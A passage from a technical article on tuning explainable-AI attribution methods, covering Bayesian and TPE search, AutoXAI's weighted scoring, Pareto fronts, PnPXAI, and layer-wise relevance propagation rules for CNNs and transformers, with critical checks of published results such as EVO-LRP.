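Suppose the best score so far is 0.70. Candidate A has a predicted score of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and candidate B has a predicted score of 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The expected improvement is 0.004 for A and 0.023 for B, so the software tries B. B is probably worse than A, but it is much more likely to improve the score by a large amount. After each trial the software updates the model and repeats the calculation.

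The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), another kind of Bayesian search, divides past trials into a small group with good scores and a larger group with the rest, and estimates how often each value occurs in each group. It then proposes values that are common among the good trials and rare among the others. TPE works well with categorical settings, such as the choice of superpixel algorithm, and with settings that exist only for some methods, such as LIME's kernel width.

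Bayesian search is most useful when each trial is slow and the budget allows only a few dozen. When trials are fast, random search is simpler and can run them all in parallel, because none depends on the others. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary the best candidates found so far, are another option for very large spaces such as LRP's rule assignments.

There is little direct evidence on which search algorithm works best for attribution methods. Kriš and colleagues' tool, o-MEGA, selects explanation methods for models that match social-media posts with fact-checked claims. In one comparison, TPE and a Gaussian process each found the best configuration in 14 trials, while an exhaustive search took 35. The exhaustive search ran for 1.11 hours and the Gaussian process for 0.67. Kriš and colleagues conclude that TPE is the best choice, but the comparison had no random search, so it doesn't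 show how much TPE gained by learning from earlier trials. If there were only 35 configurations, 14 different ones picked at random would have a 40 per cent chance of including the best.

When an attribution method involves randomness, its score varies between runs. The best score in a long search will therefore be partly due to luck, whichever search algorithm found it. The user should rerun the top few candidates with new seeds before choosing one.

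### One setting for all inputs, or one for each

A search can look for the setting with the best average score over $N$ inputs, or run separately for each input $x_i$:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, h), \qquad h_i^* = \arg\max_h J(x_i, h).$$

The separate searches can never have a lower average on the tuning score, because each input gets its own best setting. For example, suppose we explain two photographs with occlusion and get these scores:

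| | Small patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a small object | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Photograph of a large object | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The best single setting for both photographs is the large patch, which averages 0.6. Choosing a patch size for each photograph raises the average to 0.75. The tennis-ball test was similar, in that no single patch size suited both balls.

However, using separate settings for each input makes the heatmaps hard to compare. If one photograph has a compact red spot and the other a broad red area, the difference may come from the network or from the patch size. The problem is worse when people use explanations to compare cases. Two rejected loan applicants might get different reasons because their attribution scores were computed with different baselines, even if the model treated them identically.

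Tuning on one input also overfits more easily. In the SAM experiments, LIME's insertion score for one image had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across seeds. With that much noise, the best of 50 equally good candidates would score about 0.09 above its true value on average. Averaging over 100 images would reduce this error to about 0.009, if the errors are independent. Tuning on each input also takes more compute, since every new explanation needs its own search.

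A reasonable compromise is to tune only the settings that control numerical error, such as the number of Integrated Gradients steps, separately for each input. Settings that change what the attribution measures, such as the baseline or patch size, should usually stay the same for all inputs being compared. If a single patch size fails badly, running occlusion at two or three fixed sizes and showing all the maps keeps the results comparable across inputs.

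These are arguments from principle. A direct experimental comparison of per-input and per-dataset tuning seems to be missing from the literature.

### AutoXAI and the weighted sum

Most users want an explanation to have more than one property. The simplest way to search for several at once is to use a weighted sum of their scores, as AutoXAI does. *Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) describes AutoXAI as a framework that recommends both an explanation method and its settings.

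The user first picks a question, such as "Why this prediction?", and a type of explanation, such as feature scores. AutoXAI keeps the methods and metrics that fit, and the user gives each metric a weight. For each method, the software then repeats a loop: it proposes settings, produces explanations, scores them on every metric and combines the scores into one number,

$$A(h) = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c} w_q\, \mathrm{sc}_q\bigl(m_q(h)\bigr),$$

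where $m_q$ is one of the $c$ metrics, $w_q$ is its weight and $\mathrm{sc}_q$ puts it on a common scale. Scaling is necessary because the raw numbers have very different sizes. In one test, LIME's average robustness score was about −71 and its infidelity score about −5, so the robustness score would dominate an unscaled sum. The scaling uses earlier results, and since there are none at the start, AutoXAI first scores each method at its default settings.

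Cugny and colleagues tested AutoXAI with LIME and Kernel SHAP on small neural networks trained on two medical datasets. One has ten measurements for each of 442 diabetes patients, and the other, the Pima Indians dataset, has eight per person. The metrics were robustness to small changes in the input (the local Lipschitz estimate, with a weight of 1), fidelity (measured by infidelity, with a weight of 2) and brevity (the number of features in the explanation, with a weight of 0.5). The search used a Gaussian process and ran for 25 rounds.

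On the diabetes data, LIME beat Kernel SHAP at every explanation length shown. The table gives the best LIME result for explanations of one, three and five features. The last column shows the total recalculated with no weight on brevity.

| Features | Robustness (scaled) | Fidelity (scaled) | Brevity (scaled) | Total, brevity weight 0.5 | Total, brevity weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 | 0.798 |
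| 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 | 0.939 |

With the original weights, the one-feature explanation wins. Without the brevity weight, the order reverses and the five-feature explanation comes first. The user's weights therefore chose the winner. The original result was also very close to a tie. The one-feature explanation wins only if the brevity weight is above about 0.48, and the three-feature explanation wins between about 0.22 and 0.48. It is hard to believe that a doctor or data scientist could say whether brevity deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.45. (A search with other weights would also have tried other candidates, so these thresholds apply only to the three results in the table.)

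Among the published results on the Pima data, LIME with one feature ranks first for any positive weights, because it has the best robustness and fidelity and no explanation is shorter.

The scaling also affects the trade-off. Dropping one feature adds 0.30 to the scaled brevity score on the diabetes data and 0.41 on the Pima data, so the same weight of 0.5 rewards short explanations more strongly on the Pima data, though the user has not asked for that. A weight stated in raw units, such as how much infidelity the user would accept to remove one feature, is easier to judge.

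Cugny and colleagues suggest that Kernel SHAP had poor fidelity on the diabetes data because the network may not use relationships between features in the way that Kernel SHAP detects them. The way fidelity is scored may also contribute. For the model $f(x) = 3x$ with an average input of 0, the Shapley value at $x = 2$ is 6, the full difference from the average prediction. Raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, but the infidelity formula multiplies 6 by 0.1 and predicts 0.6. An exact Shapley value therefore scores poorly even on a linear model. If AutoXAI applied the published formula directly, the differences in its fidelity scores partly reflect which quantity each method computes, rather than how well it explains the network.

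Cugny and colleagues warn that a short explanation can hide a bias in the model, and they advise users to look at explanations of several lengths.

A sum without scaling can also give one metric more influence than its weight suggests. By default, o-MEGA weights faithfulness and plausibility equally. Plausibility is the overlap between an explanation and the words that human annotators marked as the reason for a match. On 512 pairs of posts and claims, occlusion ranked first, with 0.963 for faithfulness and 0.675 for plausibility, and Gradient SHAP ranked second, with 0.967 and 0.627. Most methods scored above 0.94 for faithfulness, while plausibility ranged from 0.35 to 0.68, so plausibility decided most of the ranking. A user who cared only about faithfulness would have preferred Gradient SHAP to occlusion, though by a tiny margin.

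### Saving time on the scores

Scoring an explanation can take longer than producing it. Cugny and colleagues measured this on a laptop, running LIME with its default settings on the diabetes data.

| Score | No shortcuts | Early stopping | Reusing results | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 488 s | 17.5 s | 34.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Infidelity | 11.8 s | 0.46 s | 9.3 s | 0.35 s |

At 488 seconds per candidate, 25 rounds of robustness scoring would take nearly three and a half hours. With both shortcuts they would take about half a minute.

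Early stopping stops calculating a score once further explanations barely change it. For robustness, AutoXAI keeps the altered inputs that produced the largest changes under earlier settings and tests new settings on those, instead of searching for the worst case again. For infidelity, it reuses the random perturbations and the network's outputs for them.

Reusing perturbations also means that every candidate is tested in the same way. Reusing worst-case inputs is less safe, because an input that badly disturbs the explanation at one kernel width may be harmless at another. If a different input would disturb the explanation more at the new width, that setting may look more robust than it is.

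The shortcuts also made the scores noisier. Using both raised the standard deviation from 0.64 to 3.12 for robustness and from 0.06 to 0.6 for infidelity. That much noise is acceptable for eliminating bad candidates but not for separating good ones, so the user should score the finalists again without shortcuts.

### Pareto fronts

A search can return every candidate that offers a trade-off between criteria, instead of fixing the criteria's weights in advance. These candidates form the Pareto front, which is the set of all Pareto-optimal settings. A setting is Pareto-optimal if no other setting is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

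All three LIME explanations in the diabetes table are on the Pareto front. The one-feature explanation is the shortest and most robust, the five-feature explanation has the best fidelity, and the three-feature explanation has better fidelity than the first and is shorter than the second. None of the three published Kernel SHAP results is on the front, because LIME was more robust and more faithful at the same length. A user who saw the front would learn that the choice was between lengths, and that going from one feature to three improved fidelity more than going from three to five.

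A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose settings A, B and C score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two criteria. All three are Pareto-optimal. If the weights add up to 1, C gets 0.45 and the better of A and B gets at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects C. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (2021) objects to combined objectives for this reason and argues for showing users the whole Pareto-optimal set, since the scores only approximate what users want.

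A Pareto search takes more computation and makes the final decision harder. When *Explainable Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tuned one threshold of a rule-based explanation method with and without a Pareto search, the Pareto search made it easier to balance the metrics but took longer because it needed several runs. The Pareto front also grows with the number of criteria. Among 25 candidates with unrelated scores, about four will be on the front for two criteria and about eight for three. It therefore helps to use only two or three criteria and leave out any score that measures nearly the same thing as another.

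Someone still has to choose one setting from the front. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) leaves this choice to the decision-maker, because no point on the front is better than another without further criteria. The intended use can supply those criteria. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) collects earlier findings on which properties matter for different tasks. For example, faithfulness matters more than simplicity for auditing a model, while robustness matters more than faithfulness for reasoning about how a changed input would alter the output.

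It is often easier to set a minimum for one criterion and optimise another. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes such a metric, effective complexity, which is the smallest complexity that keeps faithfulness acceptable. In the diabetes table, requiring a scaled fidelity of at least 0.95 leaves the explanations with three and five features, and the user would choose the one with three. The same approach can find C in the example above, because C has the best score on the second criterion when the first must be at least 0.4. A minimum is also easier to defend than a weight, because the user can say what level of error is tolerable and why.

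### PnPXAI and current tools

AutoXAI's tests of attribution methods used small tables of medical measurements. PnPXAI, the framework of Kim and colleagues, handles images, text, time series and questions about images. It detects the architecture of the user's network, then filters out attribution methods that don't suit the network or the type of data. The user picks one of the remaining methods and a metric, such as the area between perturbation curves (ABPC), and the software searches for the method's settings that score best on that metric.

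OpenXAIProject's current documentation, *Auto Explanation*, lists grid search, random search and TPE, with TPE as the default. Each search optimises one metric, so a user who wants both faithfulness and stability has to combine them in a custom metric or run separate searches. The user can limit the number of trials or the search time, and can tune on one input or many. The package's example runs 50 TPE trials on 16 inputs, which is a small sample for distinguishing candidates with similar scores.

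PnPXAI also tunes post-processing, such as normalisation, together with the method's own settings, according to the *Optimizer* page of OpenXAIProject's documentation. Users should check which post-processing options are included, because some can remove information. Taking absolute values, for example, would change the ranking of the pixels and so the ABPC, but it would also erase the difference between evidence for and against the class.

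Other tools cover parts of the procedure. *MUPPET XAI*, a Python package, helps with scoring by comparing attribution methods on several metrics and plotting the results. For text matching, o-MEGA can search for a Pareto front as well as on a weighted sum, which makes it more flexible than PnPXAI in this respect. It runs the Pareto search with TPE or with NSGA-II and NSGA-III, two evolutionary algorithms that improve a set of candidates at once. It can also stop a trial early if partial results look poor.

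The set-up of an automated search still needs checking. In the example code for PnPXAI version 0.1.4, Kim and colleagues set the search to maximise the metric, but the comment beside that line reads "less is better". If the metric numbers follow the order in the documentation, the example uses ABPC, so the code is right and the comment is wrong. A user who trusted the comment and reversed the direction would get the worst settings in the search space, reported as the best. Comparing the result with the default score from step 4 would reveal the mistake.

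## Tuning layer-wise relevance propagation

Most attribution methods have a handful of settings, but layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can have a separate rule, with its own value, for every layer of the network. A search can therefore improve LRP a lot, but it can't try all the combinations.

### How relevance moves through a layer

LRP treats the score of the class being explained as the relevance of the output neuron. Each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, down to the pixels. If no relevance is lost between layers, the pixel attributions add up to the class score, a property called conservation.

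The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and is connected to neuron $k$ by weight $w_{jk}$, it receives

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}.$$

Suppose a neuron has relevance 1 and two inputs, both with activation 1, and weights of 2 and −1. The contributions are 2 and −1, which total 1, so the inputs receive relevance 2 and −1. These add up to 1, as they should, but over many layers such opposing pairs make a heatmap noisy. The problem is much worse when the contributions nearly cancel, because with weights of 2 and −1.9 the inputs would receive 20 and −19.

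The ε-rule replaces the denominator with $z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)$, which keeps it away from zero. With ε = 0.1, the relevances of 20 and −19 become 10 and −9.5, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so half the relevance is lost. Because the rule shrinks both relevances by the same factor, it can reduce how much relevance a neuron with nearly cancelling inputs passes back, but it can't change the proportions in which the neuron divides that relevance between its inputs.

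The γ-rule does change the division, by giving positive weights extra influence. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$,

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k.$$

For the neuron with weights 2 and −1, the results are:

| γ | Relevance of the first input | Relevance of the second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 1.05 | −0.05 |

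As γ grows, the relevance approaches 1 and 0, and the evidence against the class drops out of the explanation.

The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. With $w^- = \min(0, w)$,

$$R_j = \sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+} - \beta\,\frac{a_j w_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^-}\right)R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

With α = 2 and β = 1 (written α2β1), the example neuron again gives 2 and −1, but only by coincidence. The rule always assigns twice the neuron's relevance to the positive contributions and minus one times its relevance to the negative ones, however small the negative contributions are. If the second weight were −0.1, LRP-0 would give 1.05 and −0.05, while α2β1 would still give 2 and −1. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule ignores negative contributions, like a γ-rule with an infinite γ.

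### Composites and the size of the search

VGG-16 has 16 layers with weights. Trying six values of γ in each gives $6^{16}$, or about 2.8 trillion, combinations. At a thousand combinations a second, testing them all on a single image would take 89 years.

Most users therefore pick a ready-made assignment of rules to layer types, known as a composite. One common composite, ε+, uses α1β0 in the convolutional layers and the ε-rule in the fully connected layers. Another uses α2β1 in the convolutional layers instead. Zhang, Weaver and Castillo (2025) note in *EVO-LRP* that nobody has rigorously validated the theoretical arguments for assigning particular rules to particular depths.

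A search can also put layers into groups that share a value. With four groups, six values of γ give only 1,296 combinations.

### Rewriting the network first

LRP attributions depend on how a network is built, so the user may have to prepare the network before tuning the rules. Much of the difficulty comes from batch normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each value, divide by a standard deviation, then multiply by a learned scale and add a learned offset.

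Suppose inputs with activations 1 and 3 feed a neuron through weights 2 and −1, and batch normalisation then multiplies the weighted sum by −1. The sum is −1, so the output is 1. The first input lowered the output by 2 and the second raised it by 3. But the γ-rule, applied to the neuron with γ = 1, doubles the weight of 2 because it is positive. It then gives the first input a relevance of 4 and the second −3, so both have the wrong sign.

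Canonization avoids this by merging the two layers. Once training is over, the mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ are fixed, so batch normalisation is just a multiplication and an addition, and the layer before it can absorb both:

$$w_{\text{new}} = s\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = s\,(b - \mu) + b_{BN}, \qquad s = \frac{w_{BN}}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}.$$

In the example, the merged weights are −2 and 1. The γ-rule now gives −0.5 and 1.5, with the right signs, and the network's output hasn't changed.

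Some architectures are harder to canonize. If batch normalisation comes before a convolution that pads the image with zeros, the merged offset has to be smaller at the edges than in the middle, which an ordinary convolutional layer can't do. DenseNets have a ReLU between the normalisation and the next convolution. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, by Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, solves this by swapping the ReLU and the normalisation and giving the ReLU a threshold $z$, the input at which the normalised value crosses zero.

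The formula for that swap has a sign error that needs correcting before use. When the learned scale is negative, the new ReLU should keep inputs below $z$, but both the paper and the version published at a 2023 workshop have $-z$. With a mean of 1, a variance of 1, a scale of −1 and no offset, an input of 0 should produce an output of 1, but the printed formula gives 0. This is probably a typing error, because the DenseNet results are good. Comparing the outputs of the original and modified networks on the same images would catch it.

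### What canonization changed

Pahde and colleagues tested canonization on images from 50 ImageNet classes, and the table gives their LRP results with and without it. Faithfulness is the area over the perturbation curve, where perturbed parts of the image are filled in with blur. Localisation is the share of relevance inside a box around the object. Higher is better for both, and lower is better for average sensitivity.

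| Network and composite | Faithfulness | Localisation | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, α2β1 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.31 → 0.34 |
| VGG-16, ε+ | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18, α2β1 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.21 → 0.26 |
| ResNet-18, ε+ | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0, α2β1 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
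| EfficientNet-B0, ε+ | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121, α2β1 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.65 → 0.28 |
| DenseNet-121, ε+ | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

Canonization helped DenseNet the most, improving every score shown. For the other three networks, it usually improved localisation, had little effect on faithfulness and made the explanations slightly more sensitive to noise.

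They also tested a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes, where masks mark the objects needed for the answer. On complex questions, the share of LRP's top-scoring pixels inside the mask rose from 0.54 to 0.63. Faithfulness barely changed, from 0.45 to 0.46.

Canonization clearly failed on EfficientNet with α2β1, where it lowered faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20. On a second dataset, Pascal VOC, faithfulness fell from 0.18 to 0.11, and from 0.12 to 0.08 for the larger EfficientNet-B4. Pahde and colleagues conclude that α2β1 doesn't suit EfficientNets. But before canonization, α2β1 had the best faithfulness of the three methods they tried on EfficientNet-B0, so the problem seems to be combining it with canonization. It makes sense to include canonization in the search as an on/off setting.

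### The VGG-13 grid

In their search experiment, Pahde and colleagues used VGG-13, a smaller relative of VGG-16 with ten convolutional layers. They divided its layers into four groups: early convolutions (1–3), middle convolutions (4–7), late convolutions (8–10) and the fully connected classifier. Each group could take one of six γ values (0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10). They scored every combination with canonization on and off, for a total of $2 \times 6^4 = 2{,}592$ configurations.

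Average sensitivity depended mainly on γ in the early layers, and the other groups of layers had no visible effect on it. The classifier layers most influenced whether the heatmap changed when LRP explained a different class. For faithfulness, the best γ in the early layers depended heavily on whether the network had been canonized.

The best configurations for faithfulness, localisation and conciseness differed and produced visibly different heatmaps. All three had a high γ in the early layers, which helps by removing noise. Someone who can test only a few configurations could fix γ at a high value there and search over the remaining groups.

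For these findings, Pahde and colleagues plotted the effect of γ in each group, averaging over all 216 combinations of values in the other three. A value that does well on average may not belong to the best combination, so that combination has to be chosen from the full grid and not from the separate curves.

The canonization experiment supports the finding about the classifier. It included Excitation Backpropagation, which is equivalent to using α1β0 in every layer. The ε+ composite also uses α1β0 in the convolutions, so the two methods differ mainly in the fully connected layers. On VGG-16, the similarity between the explanations of one class and a random other class was 1.00 for Excitation Backpropagation, so the heatmap was practically the same whichever class it explained. The similarity for ε+ was 0.57.

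The likely reason is that α1β0 passes relevance down as a weighted average with no negative weights, and repeated averaging removes most of the difference between starting points. A search that optimises faithfulness could easily miss this. On the canonized VGG-16, Excitation Backpropagation scored 0.36 for faithfulness and ε+ scored 0.39, and the two tied on one of the localisation scores. Anyone tuning LRP should therefore explain a few images for two different classes and check that the heatmaps differ.

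Zero isn't the right target for class similarity either, because two classes may depend on the same object. Pahde and colleagues warn that this similarity tends to rise when relevance is better focused on the object.

### EVO-LRP

A grid search restricts each layer to a few parameter values and usually makes layers share them. EVO-LRP, a method by Zhang and colleagues, removes both restrictions. It applies one type of rule to all of VGG-16 but gives each layer its own continuous parameter, leaving 16 numbers to tune.

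They used the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), which suits problems where the objective is noisy and has no usable gradient. In each round, the software draws a population of candidates from a normal distribution,

$$h_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2 C),$$

where $m$ is the centre of the search, $\sigma$ the step size and $C$ a matrix that describes which settings tend to change together. It scores the candidates, moves $m$ toward the best ones, and adjusts $\sigma$ and $C$. If good candidates tend to have a high α in two neighbouring layers at once, $C$ records the connection, and the next round is more likely to raise both together. A grid search has no way to use such a pattern.

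Zhang and colleagues used 100 candidates per round, up to 300 rounds, and a random batch of 64 ImageNet images. A full run therefore needs 1.92 million heatmaps, plus the network runs to score them. They ran separate searches for the αβ-rule (with α at least 1 and β = α − 1) and the ε-rule (with ε between 0 and 1). The objectives were faithfulness correlation, sparseness and average sensitivity.

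| Method | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Average sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.24 | 0.481 | 0.616 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.070 | 0.481 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.355 | 0.245 | 0.415 |
| LRP-0 | 0.086 | 0.492 | 1.16 |
| EVO-LRP, αβ-rule | 1.46 | 0.670 | 0.273 |
| EVO-LRP, ε-rule | 0.058 | 0.723 | 0.852 |

The EVO-LRP paper concludes that EVO-LRP with the αβ-rule consistently beat the other methods on every score. However, LIME's average faithfulness was higher, though the paper notes that it varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 2.07 against 0.11 for EVO-LRP.

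They also searched with two objectives at a time and found nearly the same values as before. For example, one configuration reached 1.44 for faithfulness and 0.672 for sparseness. This is surprising because each score had a different best configuration on the VGG-13 grid.

### Checking the EVO-LRP results

Zhang and colleagues define their faithfulness score as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but their table lists values of 1.46 and 2.24, so the faithfulness column can't contain the score they define. The revised version of 30 September 2025 still has the same definition and values. Without knowing what the software computed, a reader can't tell whether 1.46 is good. For comparison, Pahde and colleagues measured faithfulness correlations between 0.03 and 0.05 for VGG-16 on Pascal VOC.

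The definition is also a poor objective because it uses the absolute value of the correlation. An explanation with a correlation of −0.8, which gets the effects backward, would score the same as one with a correlation of 0.8.

The sparseness formula has a different error. The revised paper prints it as

$$\mathrm{SP} = \frac{\sum_i |R_i|}{\lVert R\rVert_2}$$

and says that it lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the explanation becomes more concise. In fact it is 1 when a single feature has all the relevance and 2 when four features share it equally, so it rises as relevance spreads out. It is also never below 1, so the published values of 0.245 to 0.723 can't have come from it. The software probably computed the Gini index, the usual sparseness score in the toolkit that Zhang and colleagues cite. If so, this column is sound and only the formula is wrong. Average sensitivity supposedly also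 lies between 0 and 1, yet LRP-0 scored 1.16.

The ε-rule result raises doubts about the search. LRP-0 is the ε-rule with ε = 0, and the search could set ε arbitrarily close to 0 in every layer. It should therefore have found a setting about as faithful as LRP-0, which scored 0.086, but the tuned rule scored 0.058. Either the search for faithfulness failed or the two numbers come from different software or different images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the ε-rule being inherently stable, which leaves little to tune. That is plausible, since ε can't change how a neuron divides its relevance, but it doesn't explain why the tuned rule scored lower than LRP-0.

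The comparison also can't show how much the search contributed. Zhang and colleagues tuned EVO-LRP for the scores in the table but didn't tune the other methods. More importantly, they didn't test an untuned αβ-rule. The fairest comparison would use α2β1 or α1β0 in all 16 layers, or the ε+ composite. If one of these also had a sensitivity near 0.27, the rule would explain EVO-LRP's score, not CMA-ES. A random search with the same number of trials would be another useful control.

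A search for low sensitivity may push α toward 1, where heatmaps stop depending on the class. Zhang and colleagues don't list the values of α that their search selected, so readers can't check whether this happened or reuse the values. EVO-LRP's class-specific heatmaps separate a French loaf from a wine bottle, but Zhang and colleagues made them by subtracting a map for all classes from the map for one class. One could do the same subtraction with other attribution methods.

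The small tuning sample is less of a concern. With a standard deviation of 0.11 between images, an average over 64 images has a standard error of about 0.014, which is small compared with the differences in the table.

Zhang and colleagues also let the search choose a rule for each layer. They found this hard to tune because of the number of dimensions and the computation required, and it didn't consistently beat using a single rule throughout. They state that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied evolutionary optimisation to LRP's rules and parameters before. They don't discuss *Optimizing Post-hoc Explainability Algorithm for Finding Faithful and Understandable Explanations*, in which Tamajka, Vesely and Simko search for LRP configurations with a modified particle swarm. In a particle swarm, candidates move through the search space, each drawn toward the best settings that it and the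 rest of the group have found.

Tamajka and colleagues combine the area over the perturbation curve with a term that rewards relevance in expected regions. This term may make the explanations easier to understand, but, like any localisation score, it could hide a network's reliance on something unexpected.

### Rules for transformers

Transformers need rules that convolutional networks don't. Their usual normalisation layer, LayerNorm, computes its mean and variance afresh for every input, so canonization can't merge it into a neighbouring layer. Multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient also fails, because doubling the input of a LayerNorm leaves its output practically unchanged, and the resulting relevances therefore add up to almost zero. The standard solution is to treat the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass.

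Attention layers are the other difficulty, because they multiply a matrix of attention weights $A$ by a matrix of values $V$, and both depend on the input. If $2 \times 3$ produces an output with relevance 6, there is no obvious way to divide the 6 between the two factors. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) extended LRP to attention layers with rules that split the relevance of a product equally between its factors and use a linear approximation for the softmax function that produces the attention weights. CP-LRP, an alternative, treats $A$ as fixed and sends all the relevance through $V$. In the example, AttnLRP would give each factor 3, while CP-LRP would give all 6 to the factor from $V$.

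Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, compared the two approaches to attention and found that AttnLRP's rule preserved only 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP's preserved 0.82. On the vision transformer ViT-B, AttnLRP's rule located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. They chose CP-LRP for every network despite its lower localisation score. They also credit AttnLRP with extending conservation through the transformer block, so the 0.29 figure may partly reflect how they implemented its rule. An independent test would help establish whether it does.

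The attention rule is therefore a setting with at least two values, and it may matter more than γ. Conservation alone isn't enough to choose between them, because a uniform heatmap scaled to add up to the class score would conserve relevance perfectly. But checking conservation can reveal failures that other scores miss. When AttnLRP was extended without new rules to five networks that process images in stages of decreasing resolution, relevance either collapsed to zero or grew several times too large, yet the heatmaps still located objects well. Nishankar and colleagues added a check to their software that stops the program if any normalisation layer runs without its rule.

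"LRP" can refer to different procedures in different papers on transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the multilayer perceptron blocks. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that LRP also needs to attribute relevance to the positions of tokens. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) assigns rules to the basic operations in the network's computation graph instead of to types of layer, so the same rules can work on different architectures. Tuned settings are of little use unless they are reported with the version of LRP they belong to.

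### How researchers choose γ in transformers

Researchers often use the ε-rule for models of text and time series. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) takes its rules from AttnLRP and adds ε to keep the denominators stable. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a fast version of LRP that multiplies each input by a modified gradient, which is equivalent to the ε-rule apart from a rescaling of each layer. Both papers use ε for numerical stability, so there is little to tune.

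The γ-rule is more common for images, where plain LRP is noisier, and γ is usually set to 0.25. Nishankar and colleagues use 0.25 almost everywhere, but 0.05 for the convolutional layers of EfficientViT networks. They point out that conservation holds for every value of γ, so it can't be used to choose one.

*MambaLRP* (2024) kept γ at 0.25 and searched over where to use the γ-rule in Vision Mamba, a network that replaces attention with another way of passing information along the sequence. Each block's input projection, output projection and convolutional layers could use either the γ-rule or LRP-0, which gives only eight combinations. Using the γ-rule only in the convolutions scored best, at 4.715, compared with 4.196 for using it in all three.

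The best rule for one type of layer depended on the rules used in the others. The best combination uses the γ-rule in the convolutions, but adding it there made the score slightly worse whenever a projection also used it (4.218 fell to 4.196, for example). Tuning one type of layer at a time could therefore miss the best result, and eight combinations are few enough to test them all.

Moving a value of γ from a convolutional network to a transformer is risky for another reason. The γ-rule boosts positive weights, but a positive weight is positive evidence only if its activation is also positive. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, but the linear layers of a transformer often receive negative ones. Suppose both activations are −1 and the weights are −2 and 1. The contributions are 2 and −1, as in the first example, but now the γ-rule boosts the negative one. With γ = 0.25, the relevances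 grow from 2 and −1 to 2.67 and −1.67 instead of shrinking, and with γ = 1 the denominator is zero. *MambaLRP* uses a generalised version of the rule. *HiLRP* gives the ordinary formula, so anyone reimplementing it should check how their software handles negative activations before copying its value of γ.

### Finding an objective for transformers

CMA-ES or a small grid search could tune a transformer's γ values, and Zhang and colleagues name vision transformers as a next step for EVO-LRP. However, EVO-LRP optimises faithfulness correlation, which Nishankar and colleagues found was indistinguishable from noise for every combination of network and method they could test. Modern vision transformers are so robust that hiding an important region often barely changes their output. A search on this score would therefore mostly select configurations that scored well by chance.

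Localisation is also unreliable on datasets of large, centred objects, where a fixed blob in the middle of the picture got a nearly perfect score on one localisation test without using the image. A search could raise its score just by moving relevance toward the centre.

Shapley values are a more promising reference. Nishankar and colleagues measured how well each heatmap's ranking of image segments agreed with sampled Shapley values, using 50 images and 64 random orders per image. Pahde and colleagues had suggested searching for LRP configurations that imitate slower methods such as SHAP, and agreement with Shapley values could be the objective for that search. With 50 segments, 64 orders take about 3,200 network runs per image, or 160,000 for 50 images. The Shapley values don't depend on the LRP settings, so the user can compute them once and reuse them for every candidate. The selected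 γ would still depend on how the user divided the image into segments and what replaced the hidden ones.

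## Setting noise, baselines, sample counts and kernel widths

Most other attribution methods need a smaller hyperparameter search than LRP. Several of their settings can be chosen with a direct check or a search over a single number. Other settings depend on what the explanation is for, and for these a check can only rule out bad values.

### How many steps Integrated Gradients needs

Integrated Gradients attributions should add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so any gap between the two is numerical error. Take $f(x) = x^2$ with input 2 and baseline 0, where the exact attribution is 4. Sundararajan and colleagues evaluate the gradient at the far end of each step, which for this function gives

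$$4 + \frac{4}{m},$$

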